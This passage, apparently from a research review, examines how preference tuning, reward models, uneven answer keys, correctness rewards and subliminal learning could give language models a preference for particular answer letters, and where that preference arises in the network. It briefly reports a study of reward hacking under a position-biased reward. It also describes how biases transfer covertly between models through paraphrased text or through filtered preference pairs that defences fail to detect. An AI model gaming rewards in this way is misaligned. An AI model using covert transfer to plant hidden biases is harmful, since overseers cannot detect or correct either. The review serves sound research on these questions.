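The constant A may come from the way the answers were read out rather than from a preference. The readout gave each letter the highest score among the first tokens of several spellings. Some of these spellings start with an opening bracket, so different letters can share a first token. With β = 0.5, the right letter and the selected wrong letter had exactly the same score on about two thirds of the questions. A program that settles ties in favour of the earliest letter would then report A. Training logs for two of the three runs also show that the model ranked the training pairs correctly by the end, so DPO had changed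 something that the readout did not capture. Jia and Wu themselves call the constant A uninformative.

### Which letters do preference datasets contain?

Whether training on real preference data makes a model favour a letter depends on how often each letter appears in the chosen and rejected responses. Several large preference datasets are public, but nobody appears to have published a count of the letters in them.

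*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference data, which developers use to train reward models, and tabulated how often certain surface features appeared in the chosen response, the rejected response, both or neither. Applying the same method to each answer letter would give the difference between its frequency in chosen and rejected responses, which is what matters in the DPO formula.

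Such a count would need to include longer responses as well as single letters. If the two responses in a pair begin with "B" and "C" and then explain the answer, training on the pair still affects the offsets of B and C. But the margin *m* depends on the whole text, so the pair has little effect on the letters if the model already strongly favours the better explanation.

How developers build the pairs could matter too. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that half of the DPO pairs for OLMo 3 combine a chosen response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from a much smaller model. Small models tend to have stronger letter preferences. If the smaller model often answered A when it was unsure, A would be more common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, and DPO would push OLMo 3 away from A. This could give OLMo 3 the opposite preference to the smaller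 model's.

### When the reward favours a letter

Preference tuning with a reward model aims for a high average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. As Pan and colleagues set out, the best possible model under this objective gives response *y* the probability

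π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) × exp[*r*(*y*)/β]

where *r*(*y*) is the reward. A reward difference between two responses therefore becomes a logit difference after division by β.

Suppose the reference model gives each of four letters a probability of 25%, and the reward model scores A 0.05 higher than the others for no good reason. With β = 0.05, A gains 0.05/0.05 = 1 logit, which multiplies its weight by *e*, or about 2.72. Its probability becomes 0.25 × 2.72 / (0.25 × 2.72 + 0.75), or about 48%.

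The result depends heavily on β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. The same advantage of 0.05 would raise A's share to about 35% with β = 0.1 and to 98% with β = 0.01.

A reward advantage of 0.05 could come from a very slight preference among judges. In reward models, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is usually σ of the difference in reward, and σ(0.05) is 51.2%. So if judges picked A over an equally good alternative 51.2% of the time instead of 50%, the optimum with β = 0.05 would nearly double A's share. Slocum and colleagues give a more extreme example where 80% of raters prefer one of two responses. If both responses start with equal probability, the optimal model with β = 0.1 produces the preferred one 99.9999% of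 the time.

On a question the model can answer, the reward for being right would normally outweigh this effect. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 higher than for a wrong one, the correct answer gains 20 logits with β = 0.05, compared with 1 logit for A. On a question the model can't answer, it can't identify the right letter, so the reward for being right averages out across the letters and A's small advantage remains. This would produce the pattern Ok and colleagues observed, where the bias shows mainly when the model is unsure.

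### Reward models do score positions differently

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this kind of bias. Each prompt contained a question with options A to D, and each response was "The answer is" followed by the letter and text of one option. A reward model was right if it gave the correct response the highest score. The researchers measured accuracy with the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn.

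The table shows the standard deviation of the four accuracies in percentage points, which is the same calculation as RStd when all the right answers move together. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, here in multiple-choice form. PlausibleQA has wrong options chosen to be plausible, and BIG-bench is a mixed collection of tasks.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-bench |
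|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 19.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

Fein and colleagues summarise the deviations as 2 to 28%, though the lowest figure in their detailed results is 0.8 points. DeBERTa, an older and much weaker reward model, strongly favoured the last option. The other four reward models favoured the first option over the last.

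The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so these figures combine letter and position preferences. A second test removed the letters and listed the options in a sentence. Accuracy still depended on whether the correct option came first or last. The gap between the two positions was 24.3 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on GSM8K, but only 1.8 on MMLU and zero on BIG-bench. At least part of the bias must therefore be a position preference, and its size depends on the kind of question.

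The two 8B Skywork reward models allow a comparison between model families, because their developers used the same training pipeline on a Llama and a Qwen model. Both favoured the first option over the last, with fairly similar spreads. This gives little support to the idea that reward models push Llama and Qwen towards different letters, although Llama's and Qwen's own developers may have used quite different reward models.

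The accuracy gaps are also hard to convert into letter offsets, because the formula requires a difference in reward, and reward models use different scales. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, AllenAI's model scored chosen responses 2.81 higher than rejected ones on average, while DeBERTa's average difference was 0.005. An unearned advantage of 0.05 would be about 2% of the average difference for AllenAI's model and ten times the average difference for DeBERTa.

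Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models trained with these reward models inherit the bias. They acknowledge this and add that the choice of base model, algorithm and sampling method may also affect how far biases spread. They also note that developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice data. If preference tuning uses few multiple-choice prompts, a biased reward would have few chances to change which letters the language model favours. The reward models could also have inherited their bias from the language models they were built on.

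### Sharpening a preference the model already has

Preference tuning often makes a model's outputs less varied. If it does this by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling, it also exaggerates any existing letter preference. Suppose a model that can't tell the options apart gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. Cubing these and rescaling gives about 41%, 24%, 24% and 12%, so A goes from one and a half times as likely as D to more than three times as likely.

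The KL-regularised optimum doesn't automatically have this effect. If the reward is the same for all four letters, it leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. But sharpening follows if the reward tends to be higher for responses that the reference model already found likely. Suppose the reward includes a term α log π_ref(*y*), where α is the strength of that tendency. Inserting it in the formula for the optimum gives

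π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 3, as in the example.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and identifies this as a central cause of "mode collapse", the loss of variety after preference tuning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators prefer the responses a base model finds likelier even when the alternatives are equally correct. This bias could affect which letter a model favours even without answer letters in the preference data, if the model applies what it learned from ordinary text to its choice of a letter.

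Other causes could add to the effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that common settings, such as a weak KL penalty, tend to make the optimal policy itself concentrate its probability on a few outputs. But a loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds models whose outputs are too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

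Some evidence suggests that sharpening affects multiple-choice answers. Slocum and colleagues link the loss of variety to overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, and note that raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, effectively corrects this overconfidence. We would expect this if preference tuning had mainly multiplied the differences between the letters' logits by a constant.

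However, sharpening can explain only some increases in letter preference, because raising probabilities to a power never changes which letter is most probable. Greedy decoding and first-token readouts therefore give the same answers before and after sharpening, so letter counts, RStd, flip rate and skew do not change. Only randomly sampled answers and measures based on the probabilities themselves, such as the PriDe prior, would show a stronger preference.

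Pure sharpening cannot explain some of the changes after tuning, because it doesn't change which letter is most probable. Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and skew from the most probable letter, so sharpening alone could not have altered either. It also could not have changed Falcon-40B's favoured letter. In both cases, tuning must have changed the order of the options' scores on some questions.

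### Other preferences that appear at the DPO stage

Measuring a model's letter preferences before and after preference tuning should show whether that stage changes them. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, but researchers have tracked other preferences across the checkpoints that some developers release after each training stage.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) studied a preference for harmless tasks. In each prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral model should give "heads" and "tails" equal probability on average. Many instruction-tuned models gave more probability to the side that led to the harmless task, while base models mostly stayed close to an even split.

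In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the letter preference stayed flat from the base model through SFT, then rose sharply at DPO. RLVR increased it further in one of two prompt formats. In OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model that went through the same kinds of stages, the preference stayed near the base model's value throughout.

Nguyen suggests that the difference comes from the preference data. The Instruct pairs rank chat responses, while the Think pairs contrast a strong and a weak model's answers to reasoning tasks. The two lines also had different training before DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference data. It does show that DPO alone is not enough to create this preference. If the same is true of letter preferences, two models trained with DPO could still favour different letters.

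Parikh tracked brand recommendations across three sets of checkpoints. Models asked to name a running shoe brand usually say Nike, but they tend to pick Brooks when asked to recommend one. For 26 product categories with such a difference, Parikh gave each checkpoint a list that included both brands and compared the two brands' probabilities. The table shows how much the recommended brand's share rose between SFT and DPO.

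| Model | Rise at DPO, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 11 | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16 | 7 to 25 |

Later reinforcement learning left these shares roughly unchanged. The timing was less clear under other measures. When OLMo 3 7B wrote its answers, the change came during reinforcement learning. When OLMo 3.1 32B answered directly, the change had already begun at SFT.

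The preference data contained almost no examples that could have taught these choices. Parikh searched 260,000 OLMo 3 DPO pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The brand that models tend to recommend came first in three chosen responses and one rejected response. Choices other than brands shifted too. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO.

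Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never appears in the data. This result can hold only if training adjusts each response separately. In a neural network, all responses depend on the same weights, so training on one pair can affect answers to quite different prompts. Finding few answer letters in a preference dataset would therefore weaken the case that training directly favours certain letters, but it would not rule out an indirect effect.

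A model might pick up a letter preference indirectly, from the preferences of the model that judged the responses in its tuning data. GPT-4o rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference data. In categories where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) is a more controlled test of whether a judge can pass on a favourite animal purely through its choices between responses. It reports the strongest transfer for cats and lions under DPO.

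It is less obvious how this would work for letters. A brand has a reputation, and a judge's other choices might reflect it, for instance by showing a general taste for specialist products. Option letters have few such associations, except perhaps A as the top school grade.

Not every bias changes at DPO. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured social bias in OLMo 2 1B with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. The score was 0.591 after SFT, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 at the last RLVR checkpoint. DPO hardly affected this bias, even though it raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 36.0% to 40.2%.

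Neither Nguyen's study nor Parikh's measures letter bias, and both were designed to remove similar preferences from their results. Nguyen balanced the order of the tasks and the assignment of heads and tails, so a preference for the word "heads" or for the first task cancels out. Parikh averaged over two list orders because base models favoured the brand that came first. The results before averaging could show how strongly each checkpoint favoured a particular word or the first item, which would be a closer match to letter preference.

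The nearest published comparison for option labels is in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, which covers training with correctness rewards instead of preference tuning. The favoured letter can also change with supervised fine-tuning alone, as it did between LLaMA-30B and Vicuna-33B.

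## Can supervised examples, model-written questions or correctness rewards teach it?

The simplest way training examples can teach a letter preference is through an uneven answer key. If B is the right answer more often than D, a model that is unsure can lower its training loss by leaning towards B. Developers could easily produce such a key by accident, because they often have models write training questions, and models tend to place the right answers unevenly across the letters.

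### Where models put the right answer

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* measured where ten models put the right answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Each model wrote 1,000 four-option school questions with an answer key, 200 in each of five subjects. Llama models most often put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models put it at D too rarely.

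The table shows how often the right answer came first and the total variation distance (at most 0.75) between each model's answer key and an even spread of letters.

| Model | Right answer first | Distance from an even key |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33.1% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.1% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 19.9% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 29.3% | 0.21 |
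| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.0% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 0.33 |

More capable models did not write answer keys with a more even spread of letters. The spread also varied by subject. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's distance from an even spread was 0.10 in biology and 0.56 in history.

Other collections of model-written questions have similar answer keys. GPT-4o put about 80% of the right answers at B or C in *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), and strongly favoured the second option when it wrote the Portuguese law questions in *LegalBench.PT* (2025). *VietMed-MCQ* (2026) has 3,190 model-written questions on traditional Vietnamese medicine, and the right answer was B for 50.3% of them, A for 22.4%, C for 20.1% and D for 7.2%.

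The position of the right answer seems to be partly determined before the model writes the options. A small classifier trained on a model's internal state during the question predicted that position better than chance. Adding a chosen vector to that state moved the right answer from A to B in up to 22% of the Llama 3.2 3B questions tested, compared with 8% to 10% for random vectors. Simply instructing models to spread right answers evenly across the letters also helped, mainly with larger models and those that reason first.

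### From an uneven key to a letter offset

Supervised fine-tuning on answer letters penalises a model in the same way as pretraining does. In the additive model, it therefore pushes the offset of a letter *L* in proportion to

share of *L* in the key − average probability the model gives *L*

Suppose a developer trained a model on the VietMed-MCQ questions with their original answer key, and the model could not answer any of them. If it started with 25% on each letter, training would raise the offset of B and lower that of D until the model gave B 50.3% and D 7.2%. B would then lead D by log(50.3/7.2), or about 1.9 logits.

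As with DPO, questions the model can already answer barely change the offsets. If it knows half the answers, the other half still move the offsets towards the same values, but half as strongly. From an uneven answer key, the model would therefore mostly learn how to guess when it doesn't know the answer. It could equally learn to prefer the second position rather than the letter B, since B is always second.

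Correctness rewards could amplify an imbalance in the answer key that supervised fine-tuning would only copy. If a model can't answer the questions, its average reward for choosing a letter is that letter's share of the key, so it maximises its reward by always choosing the most common letter. If 27% of the right answers are B and about 24.3% are each of the other letters, supervised fine-tuning would raise B only to 27%. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward for B is about 0.027 higher than for the other letters. By the formula for reward-based preference tuning, that difference adds 0.53 logits to B when β = 0.05, which raises it from 25% to 36%. With β = 0.01, B would reach 83%.

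As with preference tuning, a real model would probably fall well short of these figures. Developers also usually let the model reason before it answers, so an offset has less influence on the answer.

Developers can remove the push towards certain letters by shuffling the options before training. All three projects with uneven answer keys shuffled or rotated the options before testing models on the questions. A few options are exceptions, such as "all of the above", which *LegalBench.PT* kept last.

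### Does a skewed key change answers to other questions?

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) tested this by training models on multiple-choice mathematics questions in which A was the rewarded position. On questions from outside the training set, several models chose A more often than control models trained without this bias. One of these questions offered a harmful option and an honest one, and the researchers put each in turn at A to separate the effect of position from that of content.

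The set of outside questions was small, and the paper presents the result as indicating only the direction of the effect. Further training to undo the letter preference worked quickly in some models but only partly in others. If this holds more widely, correcting the answer key late in training may not fully remove a preference learned from an earlier dataset.

Model-written questions may have given released models their letter preferences, but this is still an inference. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* suggests that GPT-4o's uneven placement of right answers may come from similarly uneven training data. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right answers, suggests that models learn to favour certain positions from data with fixed answer orders. Neither paper tests its suggestion by training a model.

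A model's position bias can also differ between writing questions and answering them. GPT-4o showed little or no bias when it answered the questions in *MORABLES*. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?*, the models that answered the questions had weaker position biases than GPT-4o had when writing them. To explain a model's letter preference, we would need to know which model wrote its training questions and whether anyone shuffled the answer options. The shortage of right answers at D recurs across question writers, which makes it a promising explanation for why some models avoid D when they answer, but those models may instead be avoiding the last position.

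Evidence from other kinds of labels suggests that label frequencies in one task can affect a model's answers in another. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on product reviews and raised the share of negative ones from about 20% to 50%. The model then called film reviews "negative" more often. This may not apply to answer letters, because the model could have learned to read reviews more harshly, and A and B have no meaning that would allow a similar effect.

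*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) trained the older language models BERT and RoBERTa on data with several possible shortcuts. The models most readily learned the shortcut based on the answer's position in a passage of text. The study's multiple-choice experiment used other shortcuts, so the result provides little evidence about option labels.

### Two options or ten

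*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* shows that correctness rewards can change how often models use each label. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on about 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They made a two-option version of each question by keeping the right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random. For each question, the model wrote eight responses with reasoning, and the reward depended only on whether the chosen option was right.

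On ten-option tests, as noted earlier, two-option training led both models to overuse A and B, while ten-option training made the spread nearly even.

During two-option training, C to J were never right, so the answer key was very uneven for a model later tested on ten options, even if A and B were each right half the time. Ordinary training data could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of two-option and four-option questions, and the right answers in each set are spread evenly across the letters. A and B are then each right in 37.5% of all the questions, and C and D in 12.5% each. A model that carried these frequencies over to four-option questions would favour A and B. Nobody appears to have measured how much this contributes to the letter preferences of released models.

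Llama was also more accurate when the training and test questions had the same number of options. On ten-option questions, it scored 58.6% after ten-option training and 52.4% after two-option training. On two-option questions, it scored 80.3% after two-option training and 77.0% after ten-option training. Some of the difference may come from the label habits, but a model trained with only one wrong option may also learn to eliminate it instead of working out the answer.

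The label counts come from responses with reasoning, so they do not show how the training changed direct answers. They also mix the effects of letter and position, because option A normally came first.

Correctness rewards may also strengthen small random differences. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulates GRPO, a common training method for such rewards, with three equally correct tokens. The model samples more likely tokens more often, so they are rewarded more often and become even more likely. Even when the three tokens started equally likely, chance differences in sampling eventually made one dominant.

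This doesn't apply directly to answer letters, because only one letter is right on each question and a model that always answers A loses reward whenever A is wrong. It could affect how the model writes the letter, since a grading program may accept "B", "(B)" and "B." equally. Training could then make the model favour one form, and a first-token readout that scores a different form would give misleading results.

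### Training that makes the letters more even

Fine-tuning can also reduce a letter preference. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. They measured bias as a letter's share of the model's answers minus its share of the answer key. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 chose C too often and Llama 3 chose C and D too often.

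Llama 2's preference for C almost disappeared after training on 75 to 125 questions from each of seven areas of law, or roughly 520 to 780 questions in all. Llama 3's preference for D also shrank. Because accuracy rose as well, Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the models learned the task instead of just matching the distribution of right answers.

That explanation is doubtful for Llama 2. Its average accuracy was still only about 36%, so better knowledge of the law can't account for much of the change. If the correct letters in the training data were fairly evenly distributed, training the model towards those frequencies would also have evened out its guesses.

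Another weakness of the comparison is that, before fine-tuning, the researchers could not extract an answer letter from 42.7% of Llama 2's responses and 30.5% of Llama 3's. With 75 training questions per area, these figures fell to 2.4% and 0.6%. The failures were more common when the prompt had no solved example, so the counts for the untuned models rely more on prompts that had one. Seeing that example could have changed which letters the models chose. The results also average over prompts that asked for the answer first and prompts that asked for the explanation first, so they only partly describe direct answers.

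*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) adds a very small set of weights to the model and trains them to make its answers depend less on the order of the options. The training needs no answer key. It reduced the study's measure of order dependence by 58% on average, and the variation in accuracy by 27%. If such a small change to the network can remove much of the bias, ordinary post-training could plausibly add or remove a similar amount unintentionally.

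Supervised fine-tuning could also strengthen a model's preference for certain letters without changing any offset. If it weakened symbol binding, the model's ability to connect an option's content with its label, the existing offsets would determine more of the answers.

### A preference that the training data never shows

A model can acquire a preference from data that contains no sign of it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the standard example, a "teacher" model that favours owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to favour owls too.

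*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests whether letter preferences spread in the same way. In seven of eight instruction-tuned models, the student became more likely to choose the teacher's favoured letter, although the training data never showed that preference. The increases ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

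The smallest of these effects, 0.2 points, is negligible at two answers in 1,000. The largest is similar to the preference for A that Zheng and colleagues found in LLaMA-30B, which chose A 9.6 points more often than an even share. Raising a letter's share from 25% to 35% requires adding about 0.48 to its logit.

Most of the tokens a teacher writes would be the same whichever letter it preferred. Suppose one teacher favours A, another favours C, and both are continuing the same list of numbers. A student learns the same thing from either teacher where both would write 305, but if one would write 305 and the other 306, the last digit depends on which teacher wrote the list, and training on it pulls the student towards that teacher. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues call such tokens divergence tokens and report that they made up about 5% to 18% of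 all tokens.

Researchers can test whether the divergence tokens carry the preference by masking them, so that the student still sees them in the text but is not trained to predict them. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking these tokens cut the shift in letter preference to a quarter of its original size, and the remaining shift was within the noise. We would expect this if the other tokens were nearly the same whichever letter the teacher favoured.

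An earlier explanation of subliminal learning was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of a particular number also raises that of an unrelated word. Schrodi and colleagues showed that subliminal learning can occur without entanglement. But in the letter study, entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly, so it may still affect the size of the shift.

The two studies also point to different parts of the network. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that fine-tuning a single early layer is enough for a student model to pick up a preference. In the letter study, researchers found the acquired preference in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, as a direction in the internal state that they could use to control it. These findings can both be true because changing an early layer alters the input to later layers.

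Phi-3-medium had inherited a similar controllable direction, but its answers did not favour the letter, so counting its answers alone would not have revealed the direction.

Subliminal learning could explain how a letter preference spreads from one model to another, but not how the first teacher acquired it. It may also be weaker in ordinary post-training than in these experiments, because developers usually combine data from many sources. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from several teachers or paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed the effect.

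Other experiments suggest that the effect can be more robust. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes work in which a bias transferred even after faithful paraphrasing of the training text, and even when the text contradicted the bias. It also describes an experiment in which a simple dataset of concise answers transferred biases between model families, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them in the data.

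Counting the letters in a dataset can therefore identify it as a likely source of a letter preference, but can't rule it out. A dataset with an even spread of correct letters, or with no multiple-choice questions, could still pass on a preference for C if a model with that preference wrote the text. A biased model might also pass on its preference by selecting the data instead of writing it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* describes a method that filters ordinary preference data, keeping only the pairs in which a biased model favours the chosen response more than an unbiased model does. Training on those pairs passes on the bias.

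## Where in the network does the letter preference arise?

A letter preference, whatever training produced it, must act through the parts of the network that compute the letters' logits. Researchers have looked for those parts by reading the network's internal states and by altering those states to see how the answer changes.

### From the right option to its letter

Current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one, and each head uses weights to set how much it copies from each position. MLPs then process the information at each position separately. Both add their output to the internal state, so the final state is the initial state plus all of these outputs.

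The network stores an output direction for every token, and a token's logit measures how well the final state matches that direction. If we ignore a rescaling step before the output, the logit of C is a sum:

logit of C = *u*_C · *h*₀ + Σ (*u*_C · output of each head and MLP)

Here *u*_C is the output direction for C and *h*₀ is the starting state. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component directly adds to C's score relative to A's.

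To answer "C", the model has to determine which option is right, connect that option with its label (symbol binding), and raise the label's logit at the last position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence for this order in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal states, to identify the right option. When they shuffled the labels, probes applied just after the last option could still identify the right option's place in the list, but not its letter. Probes could identify the letter only close to the answer.

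Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024) swapped internal states between two versions of a question with the right option under different letters. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, replacing the last position's state at layer 24 switched the answer to the other version's letter, and a single attention head was responsible. A few heads in later layers raised the chosen letter's score further, while the MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally. When the right option stayed in place and only the labels changed, from A–D to 1–4, the decisive layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the right option's place in the list and layer 29 its label.

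### Three ways a bias could enter

A component near the output could add to the logit of A on every question. This constant push would be a letter offset.

The model could also attend too much to one place in the list, creating a position bias in which the option there contributes more than its content justifies. This is plausible because *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models use position, among other signals, to retrieve paired items from a text.

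Finally, symbol binding could be weak, so that little of the information about an option's content reaches its label. We can add this to the additive model by multiplying the content score by a binding strength *s*:

score of an option = *s* × content score + letter offset + place offset

Suppose the right option leads by 1 on content and a wrong one has an offset of 0.5. With *s* = 1, the right option wins by 0.5. With *s* = 0.2, it loses by 0.3, although neither the model's knowledge nor the offset has changed.

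### A push towards A near the output

GPT-2, a family of base models from 2019, is the clearest case of a constant push towards one letter. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) tested it on questions where A was never the right answer. GPT-2 Large still answered A on 97.6% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of stored vectors. Li and Gao found a few vectors in late layers that strongly favoured A. One of them, in GPT-2 Medium, also raised the logits of "a", "an", "another" and "something", which suggests that it favoured A because of the English article rather than A's use as an option label. Some attention heads also gave more weight to the A at the start of the list than to the right label, so attention may have contributed to the preference too.

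Editing the vectors reduced the bias, and Li and Gao report a large gain in accuracy. But an edit that only suppressed A would also have raised accuracy on these questions, and a model that never answered A would have scored 100% on those with two options.

In a newer model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a preference for A at layer 20 of 28, which they suggest may reflect how common the token is. From layer 22 onwards, the results were similar for all the letters. However, the researchers averaged only over questions the model answered correctly, so the preference may persist in later layers on questions where the model's confidence is low.

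Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, looked for a shift in the internal states of instruction-tuned models that favours certain answer letters. They shuffled the options of each question and compared the internal states when the model answered wrongly with those when it answered correctly. The average difference was largest in the final layers, but this could be because internal states generally grow in size towards the output. They then set to zero the 32 rows of the output matrix that interacted most with this difference.

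In Llama 3 8B Instruct, which favoured D, this raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 52.3% to 56.7% and reduced the divergence between the model's answers and the answer key from 0.494 to 0.302. In Mistral 7B, the divergence stayed at 0.040. Mistral may still have an output push, because Choi and colleagues chose the rows by their effect on the whole vocabulary, not on the differences between the letters.

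### The heads that respond to a change of symbols

Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, changed only the labels on the answer options, using A–D, i–iv, 1–4 or x1–x4. Across five models and three benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst label sets averaged roughly 10 percentage points. The largest gap was 25.9 points, for Mistral 7B on a reading test.

Most of this gap comes from the Roman numerals. Without them, the average falls to about 3.6 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may confuse "i" with the pronoun "I". Their measure also differs from letter bias, since a model could be equally accurate with A–D and 1–4 and still favour the first label in both sets.

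Researchers used path patching on Llama 2 7B to find the components involved. They ran a question with one set of labels, then with another, and saved every attention head's output from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing one head's output with its output from the second run and holding the other heads fixed. They counted a head as important if the replacement moved the right answer's logit at least 4% of the way towards its value in the second run.

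Only a small share of the heads passed this test, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25. At the last position, the two most important heads attended mainly to the four labels, and one of them gave the most weight to the label the model chose. Less important heads spread their attention over the question and the content of the options.

Yang and colleagues then changed the outputs of the 32 most important heads in three ways. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

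| Change to the heads | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.52% | 25.51% | 37.62% | 39.06% | 13.55 |
| Set to zero | 34.51% | 32.54% | 38.79% | 35.97% | 6.25 |
| Set to their average output | 33.54% | 27.87% | 37.21% | 37.57% | 9.70 |
| Moved away from the average | 38.11% | 35.85% | 38.14% | 39.53% | 3.68 |

Moving the outputs away from the average, a method called CEDE, worked best on MMLU. On the two reading tests, it narrowed the gap about as much as setting the heads to zero did, leaving a gap of 10 to 12 points.

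Yang and colleagues treat each head's output as a fixed bias *b* plus a part *a* that depends on the answer. The average over many prompts is then about *b*. CEDE adds a multiple *k* of the difference between the output and this average, which gives

(*b* + *a*) + *k*(*b* + *a* − *b*) = *b* + (1 + *k*)*a*

By the researchers' own account, the method works by strengthening the link between answer and label. This makes the answer part larger but leaves the bias *b* unchanged. The experiment did not measure which label the model favoured before or after the change.

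The same heads may matter in other models. In models that answer questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) measured how much more attention certain heads gave to the top label than to the runner-up. Accuracy was higher for sets of labels with a larger margin.

### Weak binding after fine-tuning

Training on multiple-choice questions does not necessarily fix symbol binding. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024), Xue, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on MMLU and then moved all the right answers in the test set to one letter. The 7B model scored 65.7% with the answers at A and 45.6% with them at B. The 13B model scored 54.8% at A and 64.6% at B.

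Xue and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to weak binding. To measure binding, they asked each question with its options in every possible order and recorded how often the model chose the option text it picked most often. They then compared models trained to write only the letter with models trained to write the letter and the option's text. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the bias and this measure changed in opposite directions.

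The two measures are not independent, though. A model that always answered A would choose each of four option texts in a quarter of the orders and score 25%, even if its binding were perfect but overridden by a large letter offset. A strong offset therefore lowers the binding score by itself, so the comparisons don't show that weak binding caused the bias.

A cleaner test puts the answer in the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues used prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" followed by four colours. Every model they tested could name the colour when asked to write it, so a wrong letter had to come from the multiple-choice format. Most of the models chose the right letter nearly every time, even when they did much worse on MMLU. For those models, a complete failure to bind letters to answers is a poor explanation of errors on hard questions. But binding may still be weaker when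 the model doesn't clearly favour one answer based on its content.

### Does the model mark the right option?

On one account, models find the right label using a "correct-answer feature", a direction in the internal state at the end of each option that records how well the option fits. Later attention heads would then only have to find the option that scores highest on this feature and copy its label.

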